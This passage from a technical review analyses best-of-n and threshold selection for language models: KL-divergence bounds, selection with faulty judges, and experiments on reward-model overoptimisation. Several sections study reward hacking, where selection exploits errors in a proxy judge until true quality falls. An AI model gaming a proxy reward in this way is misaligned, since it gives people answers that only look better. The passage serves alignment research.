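| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 99.95% | 3.24 |

### Diminishing returns

The last column shows how quickly the benefit of extra samples shrinks. The first 16 samples raise the expected score by 1.77 standard deviations, and the next 984 add only 1.47. For large n, the expected maximum grows roughly as √(2 ln n). This approximation is too high at practical sample sizes, giving 2.35 for n = 16 and 3.72 for n = 1,000.

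How fast returns diminish depends on how often the generator writes exceptionally good answers. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study distributions in which the chance of a score above t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ). The expected maximum then grows at most in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ). A normal distribution has θ = 2, which gives the square root of ln n. An exponential distribution, where very high scores are more common, has θ = 1. The best of 16 exponential scores is on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 6.5 above.

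When scores have a ceiling, by contrast, extra samples soon add little. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 16 is on average 1.53 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 1.73 above, which is almost the maximum. When the score is whether an answer is correct, each sample helps only if all the earlier ones were wrong. For a generator that is right 40% of the time, the first sample adds 40 percentage points of accuracy, the second 24, the third 14 and the fourth 9.

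Mroueh connects the gain in score to the KL divergence. If scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

gain in expected score ≤ σ · √(2 · KL)

This limit applies to best-of-n, reinforcement learning and every other method of changing the generator's distribution. Doubling the gain of a method already at the limit requires at least four times the divergence. A better training algorithm can't exceed the limit, because it comes from how rarely the original generator produces high-scoring answers.

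### Comparison with the optimum for reinforcement learning

Developers who fine-tune a model by reinforcement learning usually want high rewards without moving far from the original model. The ideal result is the reward-tilted distribution, which is proportional to the original model's distribution multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and a larger β keeps the result closer to the original. No other distribution with the same KL divergence from the original model has a higher average reward, so the tilted distribution is a natural standard for judging best-of-n.

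If scores are normally distributed, multiplying their distribution by exp(r/β) shifts it towards higher scores without changing its width. The divergence is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 nats. At that divergence, the shift is 1.92 standard deviations, which is exactly Mroueh's limit. Best-of-16 raises the mean score by 1.77 standard deviations, or 92% of the limit. Best-of-n reaches 91% of the limit for n = 2 and 94% for n = 1,000.

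Gui and colleagues ask the same question about win rate. An answer at quantile u of the generator's scores beats a fresh sample with probability u, so maximising the win rate means using u as the reward. The best possible distribution is the generator's own multiplied by exp(c · u), where c sets the divergence. Best-of-n multiplies it by u^(n−1). The two factors are nearly proportional for u close to 1, where most selected answers lie. At the divergence of best-of-2, the optimum wins 67.6% of comparisons and best-of-2 wins 66.7%. This gap is the largest for any n, and it shrinks to about 0.01 percentage points at n = 16. The result assumes continuous scores with no ties, so it fits varied, open-ended answers better than short factual ones.

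The distribution that maximises average reward doesn't maximise win rate. In the normal example, at the same 1.84 nats, the reward-tilted distribution wins 91.2% of comparisons and best-of-16 wins 94.1%. The reward-tilted distribution favours extremely high scores, which raise the average, but a win by a large margin counts no more than a narrow one. Calling best-of-n "near-optimal" is therefore incomplete without saying which measure it nearly maximises.

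Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, study how close best-of-n comes to the reward-tilted distribution. They first prove that if a method stays within the same divergence as the optimum and its average reward is ε lower, it must be within ε/β nats of the optimum. For best-of-16 with normally distributed scores, this bound is about 0.29 nats. They then consider answers of m tokens and set n = exp(mδ), where δ is the divergence allowed per token. As the answers get longer, the divergence per token between best-of-n and the optimum falls to zero.

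The proof relies on the strong assumptions that tokens are independent of one another and that the reward is a sum of separate rewards for each token. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, relax the first assumption by letting each token depend on a limited number of earlier ones. The reward must still be a sum of local contributions, a form that fits a penalty for repeated words better than a judgement of whether a proof is valid.

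Both theorems also require the number of samples to grow exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, an answer of 100 tokens would need about 22,000 samples, and one of 500 tokens about 5 × 10²¹. The total divergence also may not vanish even when the divergence per token does. These theorems help explain why the two methods resemble each other, but they give no guarantee for best-of-16 on a page of text. Mroueh proves a bound for finite n when rewards lie between −M and M. The bound has a term that shrinks like 1/√n, but it also contains the factor exp(2M/β), which is about 485 million when M = 1 and β = 0.1.

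Numerical checks are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues generated random distributions and rewards over more than 1,000 possible answers, and best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the optimum for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible answers, the difference stayed below 0.5 nats. Their rewards were logarithms of random probabilities, which may have helped. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, for continuous rewards without ties, best-of-n matches the reward-tilted distribution exactly if and only if

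r = b + β(n − 1) · ln u

for some maximum reward b. Drawing the random probabilities uniformly would produce almost exactly this pattern. In general, the agreement depends on the shape of the reward distribution, and a pattern that gives an exact match for one n and β need not do so for another pair.

*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives a rough conversion between the two methods by approximating best-of-n with a reward-tilted distribution, under assumptions it describes as strong. In this conversion, β is approximately the standard deviation of the scores divided by √(2 ln n). Going from 16 samples to 1,000 lowers β by only a little over a third, another sign of diminishing returns.

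### The cost of a threshold

Accept-or-resample with a fixed threshold has a simpler cost. If a share a of the generator's answers would pass, every passing answer becomes 1/a times as likely and every other answer becomes impossible. The logarithm of the factor is the same for all returned answers, so

KL = −ln a

If one answer in ten passes, the divergence is 2.3 nats. This value is exact even when answers tie or few answers are possible, unlike the value from the best-of-n formula. If no answers tie, the accepted answers are spread evenly over the top share a of the ranking, so their win rate against a fresh sample is 1 − a/2.

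Beirami and colleagues find that best-of-n has a higher win rate than a threshold at the same divergence from the generator's distribution. At 1.84 nats, best-of-16 wins 94.1% of comparisons, while a threshold that accepts the top 16% of answers wins 92.0%. But the threshold makes better use of computation, since it needs only 6.3 samples on average. With an average of 16 samples, it can accept just the top sixteenth of answers. It then wins 96.9% of comparisons and, with normal scores, gains 1.97 standard deviations instead of the 1.77 from best-of-16, at a divergence of 2.77 nats.

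These figures assume that the same share of answers passes on every prompt, but with a fixed passing score, the share usually varies. If 90% of answers pass on half of the prompts and 1% on the other half, the average divergence is 2.36 nats. Applying the formula to the overall pass rate of 45.5% would give only 0.79. A program can estimate the divergence without knowing any pass rate. Beirami and colleagues prove that if the program accepts its Mth attempt, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals the divergence on average. Acceptance on the fourth attempt counts as 1.83 nats in the average, and acceptance on the first counts as zero.

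*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) derives a related bound for filtering out offensive text, with a separately trained classifier as the judge. The analysis assumes that the filter still accepts a failing text with a small probability ε, so that it can't reject forever. Filtering can then divide a document's probability by at most 1/ε. The model's loss per token (the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives each token) therefore rises by at most −ln ε divided by the document's length in tokens. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and a document of 1,000 tokens, that is at most 0.018 nats per token. This bound limits how much probability any document can lose, whereas −ln a measures the average change among the texts that users receive.

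Welbl and colleagues present this result as a warning. Filtering with a classifier that flagged every text mentioning female actors would satisfy the same bound, even though it would almost eliminate those texts. KL divergence has the same weakness. If 10% of a generator's texts mention women and a filter removes all of them, the divergence is only 0.11 nats, less than that of best-of-2.

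## Theory: selection with a faulty score

When a judge makes mistakes, drawing more samples no longer guarantees a better answer. Quality may rise more slowly than with an accurate judge, level off early, or fall below what the generator achieves without selection, depending on which answers the judge scores wrongly. The formulas below apply to any judge, including a generator that scores its own answers, but most of the experiments used unit tests or separately trained reward models.

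### A judge that answers yes or no

Consider a single prompt. The generator is right with probability p. The judge accepts a share t of the right answers (its true-positive rate) and a share f of the wrong ones (its false-positive rate). An answer is both right and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f, so

share of accepted answers that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

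If the generator is correct 40% of the time (p = 0.4) and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers (t = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (f = 0.3), then 67% of the accepted answers are correct (0.36/0.54). If the judge accepts 80% of wrong answers instead, that share falls to 43%, hardly better than the 40% the generator achieves without a judge.

Extra attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't raise this ceiling. In accept-or-resample, attempts are independent, so an answer accepted on the fiftieth attempt is no more likely to be right than one accepted on the first. Best-of-n with a yes-or-no score and random tie-breaking approaches the same ceiling as n grows. In the 67% example, its accuracy is 54% for n = 2, 64% for n = 4 and 67% for n = 16.

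The formula is simpler when written in odds:

odds of being right after acceptance = p/(1 − p) · t/f

For a given generator, final accuracy depends only on the ratio t/f. If a judge became stricter and accepted half as many right answers and half as many wrong ones, final accuracy would be the same, but the program would need twice as many attempts. False negatives therefore increase computation, while false positives limit accuracy. Hard questions require a much higher t/f. To make 90% of accepted answers right, t/f must be 13.5 when the generator is right 40% of the time, and 171 when it is right 5% of the time.

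For a model that judges its own answers, f depends on whether its mistakes in judging match its mistakes in writing. Suppose half of its wrong answers come from a misconception and half from careless slips, and it accepts 90% of the first kind and 5% of the second. It then accepts 47.5% of its wrong answers overall (f = 0.475), and about 95% of those come from the misconception. Resampling removes most of the slips but keeps returning answers based on the misconception.

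### Why pooling problems can mislead

A judge can tell easy questions from hard ones without being able to choose among answers to the same question. Pooling several prompts can make such a judge look helpful. Suppose a model always solves one problem and never solves another, so filtering can't change its accuracy on either. If the judge accepts 90 of 100 answers to the first problem and 30 of 100 answers to the second, 75% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 50% of all answers.

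The verifier gain appears to be 25 percentage points, yet a user who needs both problems answered still gets one right answer and one wrong one. Knowing which problem is harder would help only if the system could decline a question. To measure the benefit of selection, a researcher has to calculate the accuracy of accepted answers for each problem and then average over problems, which here gives 50%. The same caution applies when measuring verifier gain in reasoning models.

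### Why the best number of attempts can be small

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect of false positives on programming tasks. As the judge, they used human-written unit tests, which run a program and check its output. HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of small programming tasks, come with fairly limited tests, and later versions add many more. The researchers accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the extended tests to decide which programs were really correct. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

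Weaker models wrote a larger share of programs that passed the limited tests but failed the extended ones. Even with unlimited attempts, several models would be less accurate than GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, with a single attempt. The effect came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests. The researchers left open what would happen if a language model wrote the tests itself.

They then added a penalty for mistakes. A correct program earned 1 point, an incorrect program that passed lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding no passing program earned nothing. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. When the penalty was more than 1 point, the best number could be zero.

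This preference for a few attempts arises because tasks differ in difficulty. On any one prompt, the ceiling is constant and an accepted answer has the same expected value whenever it arrives, so the program should either keep trying or never start. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, half of the tasks have p = 0.8, and the other half have p = 0.02. If a mistake loses 1 point, the average score per task is 0.31 with one attempt, 0.37 with two and 0.18 with sixteen. Most easy tasks get an accepted answer within two attempts. Later attempts mainly produce accepted answers to hard tasks, and 84% of those are wrong.

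### Random error in a numerical score

With a numerical score, errors can be much less harmful. Suppose the score is the true reward plus an error, both are normally distributed, and the error is independent of the true reward. Write σ_v for the standard deviation of the true reward, σ_e for that of the error, and m_n for the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.77 for n = 16. The selected score is on average m_n · √(σ_v² + σ_e²) above the mean, and a share σ_v²/(σ_v² + σ_e²) of that excess is true reward. Therefore

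expected gain in true reward = m_n · σ_v² / √(σ_v² + σ_e²)

If the error varies as much as the true reward, selecting the best of 16 samples raises the true reward by 1.77/√2, or about 1.25, of its standard deviations. The score rises by 2.50 in the same units, so half of the apparent improvement is error. With this score, it takes about 100 samples to gain the 1.77 standard deviations that an accurate score would give with 16.

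Under these assumptions, more samples always help. If the reviews' errors were independent, averaging four reviews per answer would raise the gain of best-of-16 from 1.25 to 1.58 standard deviations. Independence is doubtful when a model judges its own work, because a gap in its knowledge can affect both the answer and the review.

### Rare, very large errors

Normally distributed errors do relatively little harm to selection because extremely large ones almost never occur. Suppose instead that one answer in 1,000 has a feature that earns it an enormous score regardless of its quality, and that the judge scores every other answer perfectly. If quality is normally distributed, best-of-16 gains 1.74 standard deviations, almost as much as with a perfect judge. Best-of-100 gains 2.27, but best-of-1,000 gains only 1.19, because the sample usually includes at least one misleading answer, which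 the judge then selects. Best-of-10,000 gains almost nothing.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. They consider answers whose score exceeds a threshold and ask what happens to their average true reward as the threshold rises. The answer depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of very large errors shrinks. Both of their results assume that the error is independent of the true reward:

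- If the error has a heavy tail, such as a power law, and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter one, the average true reward falls back to the generator's own average. A very high score then almost always reflects one huge error.
- If the error has a tail light enough, as a normal distribution does, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit.

A limit on KL divergence doesn't prevent the first outcome. A method can assign a total probability of c/t to answers whose error exceeds t, for some fixed c. This raises the average score by about c, but the divergence from the generator approaches zero as t grows. Such a distribution exists, but a particular training run may not find it.

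Kwa and colleagues checked the scores of two trained reward models for heavy tails. In the clearest test, the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normally distributed, which suggests that the errors were light-tailed too. A "yes" probability can't exceed 1, so the heavy-tail theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But a bounded score can still fail, for example by giving many wrong answers a score near 1.

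Even light-tailed errors can mislead selection if they depend on the quality of the answer. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores answers exactly if they are more than one standard deviation from the mean, and adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but almost all the highest scores go to ordinary answers with large positive errors, so the true reward of the selected answer can't keep growing. Kwa and colleagues put its limit at the generator's average. Direct calculation puts it one standard deviation higher, because even among ordinary answers the better ones are more likely to get an extreme score.

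In earlier experiments with trained reward models, true reward eventually fell under strong selection. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, so they suspect that dependence between error and quality caused the decline.

### When wrong answers have the highest scores

An error that depends on quality can make selection help at first and then do harm. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this for questions with definite right answers. They assume that samples are independent, that scores are continuous, and that right and wrong answers to the same problem have separate score distributions. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest score among the right answers exceeds the highest among the wrong ones.

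With few samples, accuracy depends mostly on the typical scores of right and wrong answers. Going from one sample to two raises accuracy if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. As the number of samples grows, accuracy comes to depend on the highest scores in each group. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, and right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, adding samples first raises accuracy and then lowers it.

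Suppose the generator is right 40% of the time. Right answers have scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Numerical integration gives these results:

| Samples | 1 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the selected answer | 40% | 50% | 55% | 51% | 36% | 15% |

The probability that an answer is right first rises with its score and then falls. An answer that scores 1.8 is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for one that scores 3 and only 8% for one that scores 5. Since a larger n selects a higher score on average, best-of-n eventually selects answers whose scores are too high to be good evidence that they are right.

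Yano and colleagues estimate the point where the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score as

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ and σ are means and standard deviations, c marks correct answers and w marks wrong ones. In the example, n* is about 7, close to the best n of 6. If wrong answers had a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1.5, n* would be about 3,000. A modest change in the spread of scores can therefore decide whether a practical number of samples is safe. The formula is also only a rough approximation. It leaves out the generator's accuracy, and it locates the crossing of the two maxima, which isn't exactly where accuracy peaks.

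If right answers' scores have a lower mean but a larger standard deviation than wrong answers' scores, accuracy falls at first and later rises as the number of samples, n, grows. If the standard deviations are equal and right answers have the higher mean, accuracy keeps improving. Even when accuracy approaches 100%, the error rate with an imperfect score can shrink only as a power of n. With a perfect judge, the error rate is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that a single sample is right, so it shrinks exponentially.

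The paper proposes a stopping rule that does not require knowing the correct answers. The rule fits two normal distributions to the scores of the sampled answers, treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers, and calculates n*. If the wrong answers appear to have the larger spread, it stops near n*. The researchers report that tests on synthetic data and on scores from real reward models agree with the theory. When a model judges itself, labelling the two groups is the risky step, because if the model scores a common wrong answer above the right one, the rule treats the wrong answers as right.

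### Regret and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study what any selection method can guarantee without assumptions about the shape of the score's errors. They assume that rewards lie within a fixed range, here 0 to 1, and that the score has a mean squared error of ε² on the generator's own answers to the prompt. The score usually comes from a separate reward model, but the analysis also applies to a score derived from the generator.

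They compare a selection method with a comparator, a distribution over answers that would have a high true reward. Regret is the comparator's average true reward minus the method's. The achievable regret depends on coverage, which they measure in two ways. Both use the ratio of an answer's probability under the comparator to its probability under the generator:

- The average coverage coefficient C is the mean of this ratio over the comparator's answers.
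- The uniform coverage coefficient C∞ is the largest value of the ratio for any answer.

A low coefficient means good coverage. If the generator is right 40% of the time and the comparator is the generator restricted to right answers, the ratio is 2.5 for every right answer, so both coefficients are 2.5. But if the ratio is 1,000 on 0.1% of the comparator's output and about 1 on the rest, C is about 2 while C∞ is 1,000. For long, open-ended texts, C∞ can grow exponentially with length.

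A judge's errors can do more harm when coverage is poor. If good answers make up a share 1/C of the generator's output, and the judge's mean squared error over all output is ε², its mean squared error on the good answers can be as high as C · ε². Huang and colleagues prove that for any method and any C of at least 16, there are cases where the regret is at least ¼ · √(C · ε²). With C = 25 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.125. No amount of computation can remove this regret, because the judge's score lacks the necessary information.

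Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound on the regret of best-of-n is

C/n + √(n · ε²)

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparator's. The second term grows, because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely, so the mean squared error among selected answers can be up to n times the average over all the model's answers. For example, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 can come from an error of 0.1 on one answer in 100, or an error of 1 on one answer in 10,000, which can give a worthless answer a perfect score. A sample of 100 answers will often include an error of the first kind but rarely one of the second, while a sample of 10,000 will often include the second kind too. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n loses about as much as the second term allows. This proves that a large n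 can do harm in the worst case, though not with every judge.

Choosing n to balance the two terms gives a regret of about (C · ε²)^(1/3). With C = 2.5 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.29, while the best possible guarantee is about 0.16. Best-of-n provably can't close this gap in general, even with the ideal n.

Best-of-n does better if C∞ is small. The first term of the bound becomes exp(−n/C∞), so n needs to be only about C∞ · ln(1/ε), or six in this example. The regret is then about √(C∞ · ε²), apart from a logarithmic factor. If the reward is either right or wrong and the comparator is the generator restricted to right answers, C∞ equals C, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes close to the best possible guarantee. Choosing n is difficult because the ideal value depends on the judge's error and the generator's coverage, and both can vary from prompt to prompt.

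Huang and colleagues' alternative, Inference-Time Pessimism, uses one setting for the amount of computation and another for how strongly to trust the score:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Give an answer with score r the weight max(0, (r − λ)/β), and choose λ so that the average weight is 1.
3. Use rejection sampling to return an answer with probability proportional to its weight. If no attempt is accepted, return a plain sample.

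A larger β makes the program's choice depend less on the scores. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. With β = 0.2, λ is 0.43, and the program returns the answers with probabilities 58%, 33%, 8% and 0%. With β = 0.05, it always returns the answer that scored 0.9, as best-of-4 would.

For a fixed β, no answer can become more than about 1/β times as likely as under the generator, however large N is. This limit keeps very rare answers with mistakenly high scores from dominating. With β set to √(ε²/C), the method achieves the best possible regret apart from a constant factor. More samples can't bring performance below the guarantee, but performance that starts above the guarantee can decline towards it. The ideal β is hard to set in practice because it depends on the same unknown quantities as the ideal n. Reaching the guarantee also takes somewhat more samples than best-of-n needs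 for its weaker one.

The researchers tested the method with Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the generator and four separately trained reward models as judges. On the GSM8K maths problems, best-of-8,192 with the smallest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the alternative, with the best β, raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the alternative by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, which fits the theory because all the tasks had right-or-wrong answers, where the two coverage coefficients can coincide.

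### Win rate instead of average reward

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that this analysis, which Block also worked on, uses the wrong measures for open-ended tasks. Like Gui and colleagues, they prefer win rate to average reward. They also object to squared error, because multiplying every score by ten changes the error but not which answer best-of-n selects.

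The new paper therefore measures performance by win rate against a fresh sample from the generator. It measures the judge's error, ε_pw, by how often the judge and the true reward disagree about which of two generator samples is better, counting half a disagreement when only one of the two rates the samples as tied. It measures coverage by E_M, the total amount by which the comparator's probabilities exceed M times the generator's. For example, if the comparator draws evenly from the best 1% of the generator's answers, it produces each of those answers with 100 times the generator's probability. E_M is then 50% for M = 50 and zero for M = 100 or more.

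Under these measures, best-of-n has a regret of at most about n · ε_pw plus E_n, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Sriraman and Block prove that no method based on sampling and scoring can improve on the guarantee of best-of-n with a well-chosen n by more than a logarithmic factor. Their proof assumes that no single answer has positive probability, which is a reasonable approximation for long texts but not for short factual answers. Best-of-n does better here than in the earlier analysis because the worst cases there relied on a few rare answers with very high rewards, which barely affect a win rate.

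The two papers are consistent. Average reward can fall a lot even when the pairwise error is small, so the earlier result still applies when the size of a mistake matters. When answers are either right or wrong, win rate and accuracy measure the same thing, and both papers' results support best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

A large n is still dangerous under either measure, since n · ε_pw keeps growing. The guarantee is also weak at the error rates of real judges. The self-judging model that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned disagreed with human choices on 32% of unseen pairs. At that error rate, the first term of the full bound, including its logarithm, exceeds 1 at n = 3 if the unstated constant is 1, and a bound on win rate above 1 is uninformative. Selection may still work well. In the earlier example with independent normal errors as large as the variation in quality, the judge gets 25% of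 pairs wrong, yet best-of-16 beats a fresh sample about 83% of the time. Worst-case theory has to allow for errors concentrated on the highest-scoring answers, whereas independent errors are spread across all answers.

### Softer ways to select

Sriraman and Block propose a simple way to limit the harm from drawing many answers. The program draws N answers, ranks them by score, and returns one at random from the top N/M. With N = 64 and M = 16, it picks one of the top four. As N grows, this approaches accept-or-resample with a threshold that passes the best 1/M of answers. The method makes no answer much more than M times as likely as it was under the generator, so the risk no longer grows with N. The regret is at most about E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/N.

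In the example where wrong answers have the more variable scores, choosing at random from the top sixth of any large number of samples gives about 55% accuracy, and choosing from the top sixteenth gives 49%, compared with 15% for best-of-1,000. With a perfect judge, choosing from the top four of 64 is only slightly worse than best-of-64, winning 96.2% of comparisons with a fresh sample instead of 98.5%. A developer still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual method where a decline at large n isn't a concern. They also show that Huang and colleagues' method can be far worse than theirs on win rate.

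Soft best-of-n, which Li and colleagues used, picks one of n answers at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) study overoptimisation during selection, which they call inference-time reward hacking. Sriraman and Block group Khalaf and colleagues' work with soft best-of-n and other remedies, and write that none of them has substantially better theoretical guarantees than best-of-n.

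The same example shows why softening helps less than it might seem. With many samples, soft best-of-n approaches the reward-tilted distribution, and the odds of a right answer become

p/(1 − p) · exp( (μ_c − μ_w)/β + (σ_c² − σ_w²)/(2β²) )

The best β is 1.25, which gives 50% accuracy. Below β = 0.625, accuracy is worse than the generator's original 40%. A fixed β stops extra samples from making selection more and more extreme, but too small a β causes the same problem as too large an n.

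Collecting more evidence about the candidates can also improve selection without making it more cautious. In *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a program checks individual claims that several candidates share, so one check can support some candidates and count against others. The paper proves that extra checks can raise the expected quality of one selected answer by at most √(I/2), where I is the information, in nats, that the checks add about the candidates' quality. The bound applies to quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and requires a technical assumption about its spread. If the only uncertainty is a yes-or-no fact with even odds, a check that is right 60% of the time adds about 0.02 nats, so it can raise expected quality by at most about 0.10. In the paper's experiments on medical images, a larger model from the same family did the checks, so the generator wasn't relying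 on its own judgement.

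## Experiments with a simulated true reward

To find out when selection starts to do harm, researchers have to measure the true reward of the selected answers at many values of n. The differences are often small, so a reliable curve would take a very large number of human judgements. Several research groups have instead used a large reward model in place of human judges. The discriminator in these experiments is a smaller reward model trained for the purpose, so the generator never judges its own answers.

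### A large model in place of people

The design has five steps:

1. The generator writes pairs of answers to many prompts.
2. The large reward model scores both answers in each pair, and the program marks the one with the higher score as preferred.
3. A smaller reward model learns from these labels, as it would from human choices.
4. The generator writes n answers to a new prompt, and the program selects the one that the smaller model scores highest.
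5. The large model scores the selected answer.

The large model's score is defined as the true reward, and the smaller model's score is the proxy reward. Scoring another answer takes little computation, so researchers can measure the true reward at values of n too large to test with people.

Most later work builds on the experiment in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used only models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The standard, which supplied the true reward, was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers set aside 10% of them for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The main generator had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned from human demonstrations to follow instructions. The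 researchers shifted all scores so that the generator's average was zero, and scaled the true reward to a standard deviation of 1.

They also reused the same samples for every n. Suppose a program has N answers to a prompt and ranks them by proxy reward from 1 (worst) to N (best). The answer at rank i wins in a random group of n if the other n − 1 members all rank below it, which has probability

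C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers and n = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Averaging the true rewards with these weights gives the expected result of best-of-2 without generating anything new.

Results for a single prompt can be erratic, and the smooth curves appear only after averaging over many prompts. In one example, a proxy with 12 million parameters chose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which is right. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the standard scored much lower. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, which the standard scored higher than the sponge.

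### The curve for best-of-n

Gao and colleagues describe the average true reward of the selected answer by

R = d · (α − β · d), where d = √KL

For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at the start, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. Both depend on the proxy and are fitted to data.

The researchers chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the true reward well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had. They found no equally reliable formula for the proxy reward, which kept rising roughly in proportion to d.

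The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks where this equals zero:

d = α / (2β), with a peak height of α² / (4β)

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.3, the peak is at d = 1.67, or 2.78 nats, which corresponds to about 43 samples.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
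| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The curve is symmetric in d but very lopsided in n. Best-of-4 achieves 73% of the largest possible gain with less than a tenth of the samples needed to reach the peak. Past the peak, the gain falls to zero only at about 180,000 samples. A user who doesn't know where the peak is therefore loses little by choosing a small n. The peak's position is also very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.2 moves the peak from 43 samples to about 1,400 and raises its height from 0.83 to 1.25.

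As the theory for faulty scores shows, independent, normally distributed errors slow the rise of the true reward but can't produce such a peak. Gao and colleagues think such errors explain part of the gap between the two rewards from the start, but that the later decline happens because strong selection favours answers unlike those the proxy learned from, where its scores are less reliable. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful. This is their interpretation, and they didn't test it separately.

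### What moved the peak

Larger proxies gave better results. In the main comparison, where each proxy learned from 90,000 labels, α and β changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. This let the researchers predict the height of the peak for proxies of different sizes.

More labels also helped, but the pattern was less regular. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this threshold. Gao and colleagues warn that this second result contradicts some of OpenAI's other, unpublished findings and may be specific to their experiment. Training on four times as much new data improved the true reward substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference.

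The size of the generator mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter generator wrote better answers to begin with than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from selection, but its true reward peaked at nearly the same divergence. The gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same for both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) still cites this result and points out that it rests on only two sizes.

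In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences as the simulated true reward. The generator had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. They tested up to 12,500 samples for each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours of computation on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

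They found the decline hard to see in that range until they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats the 2022 results as proof of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The replication supports the weaker conclusion that the decline occurs with some proxies, but with others may not appear within any number of samples a user would pay for.

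Coste and colleagues also trained five proxies on the same labels, with different random starting points, and compared three ways of combining their scores:

- The mean of the five scores.
- The lowest of the five scores.
- The mean minus λ times the variance, which penalises disagreement.

Suppose four proxies give an answer 0.5 and the fifth gives it 3.0. The mean is 1.0, so averaging would choose this answer over one that all five score at 0.8. Taking the lowest score gives it only 0.5, as does the third method with λ = 0.5, so both of these cautious methods would choose the other answer.

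With the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three methods raised the true reward at n = 12,500 by about 30% over a single proxy, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The true reward did not decline at any n tested with the two cautious methods, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy.

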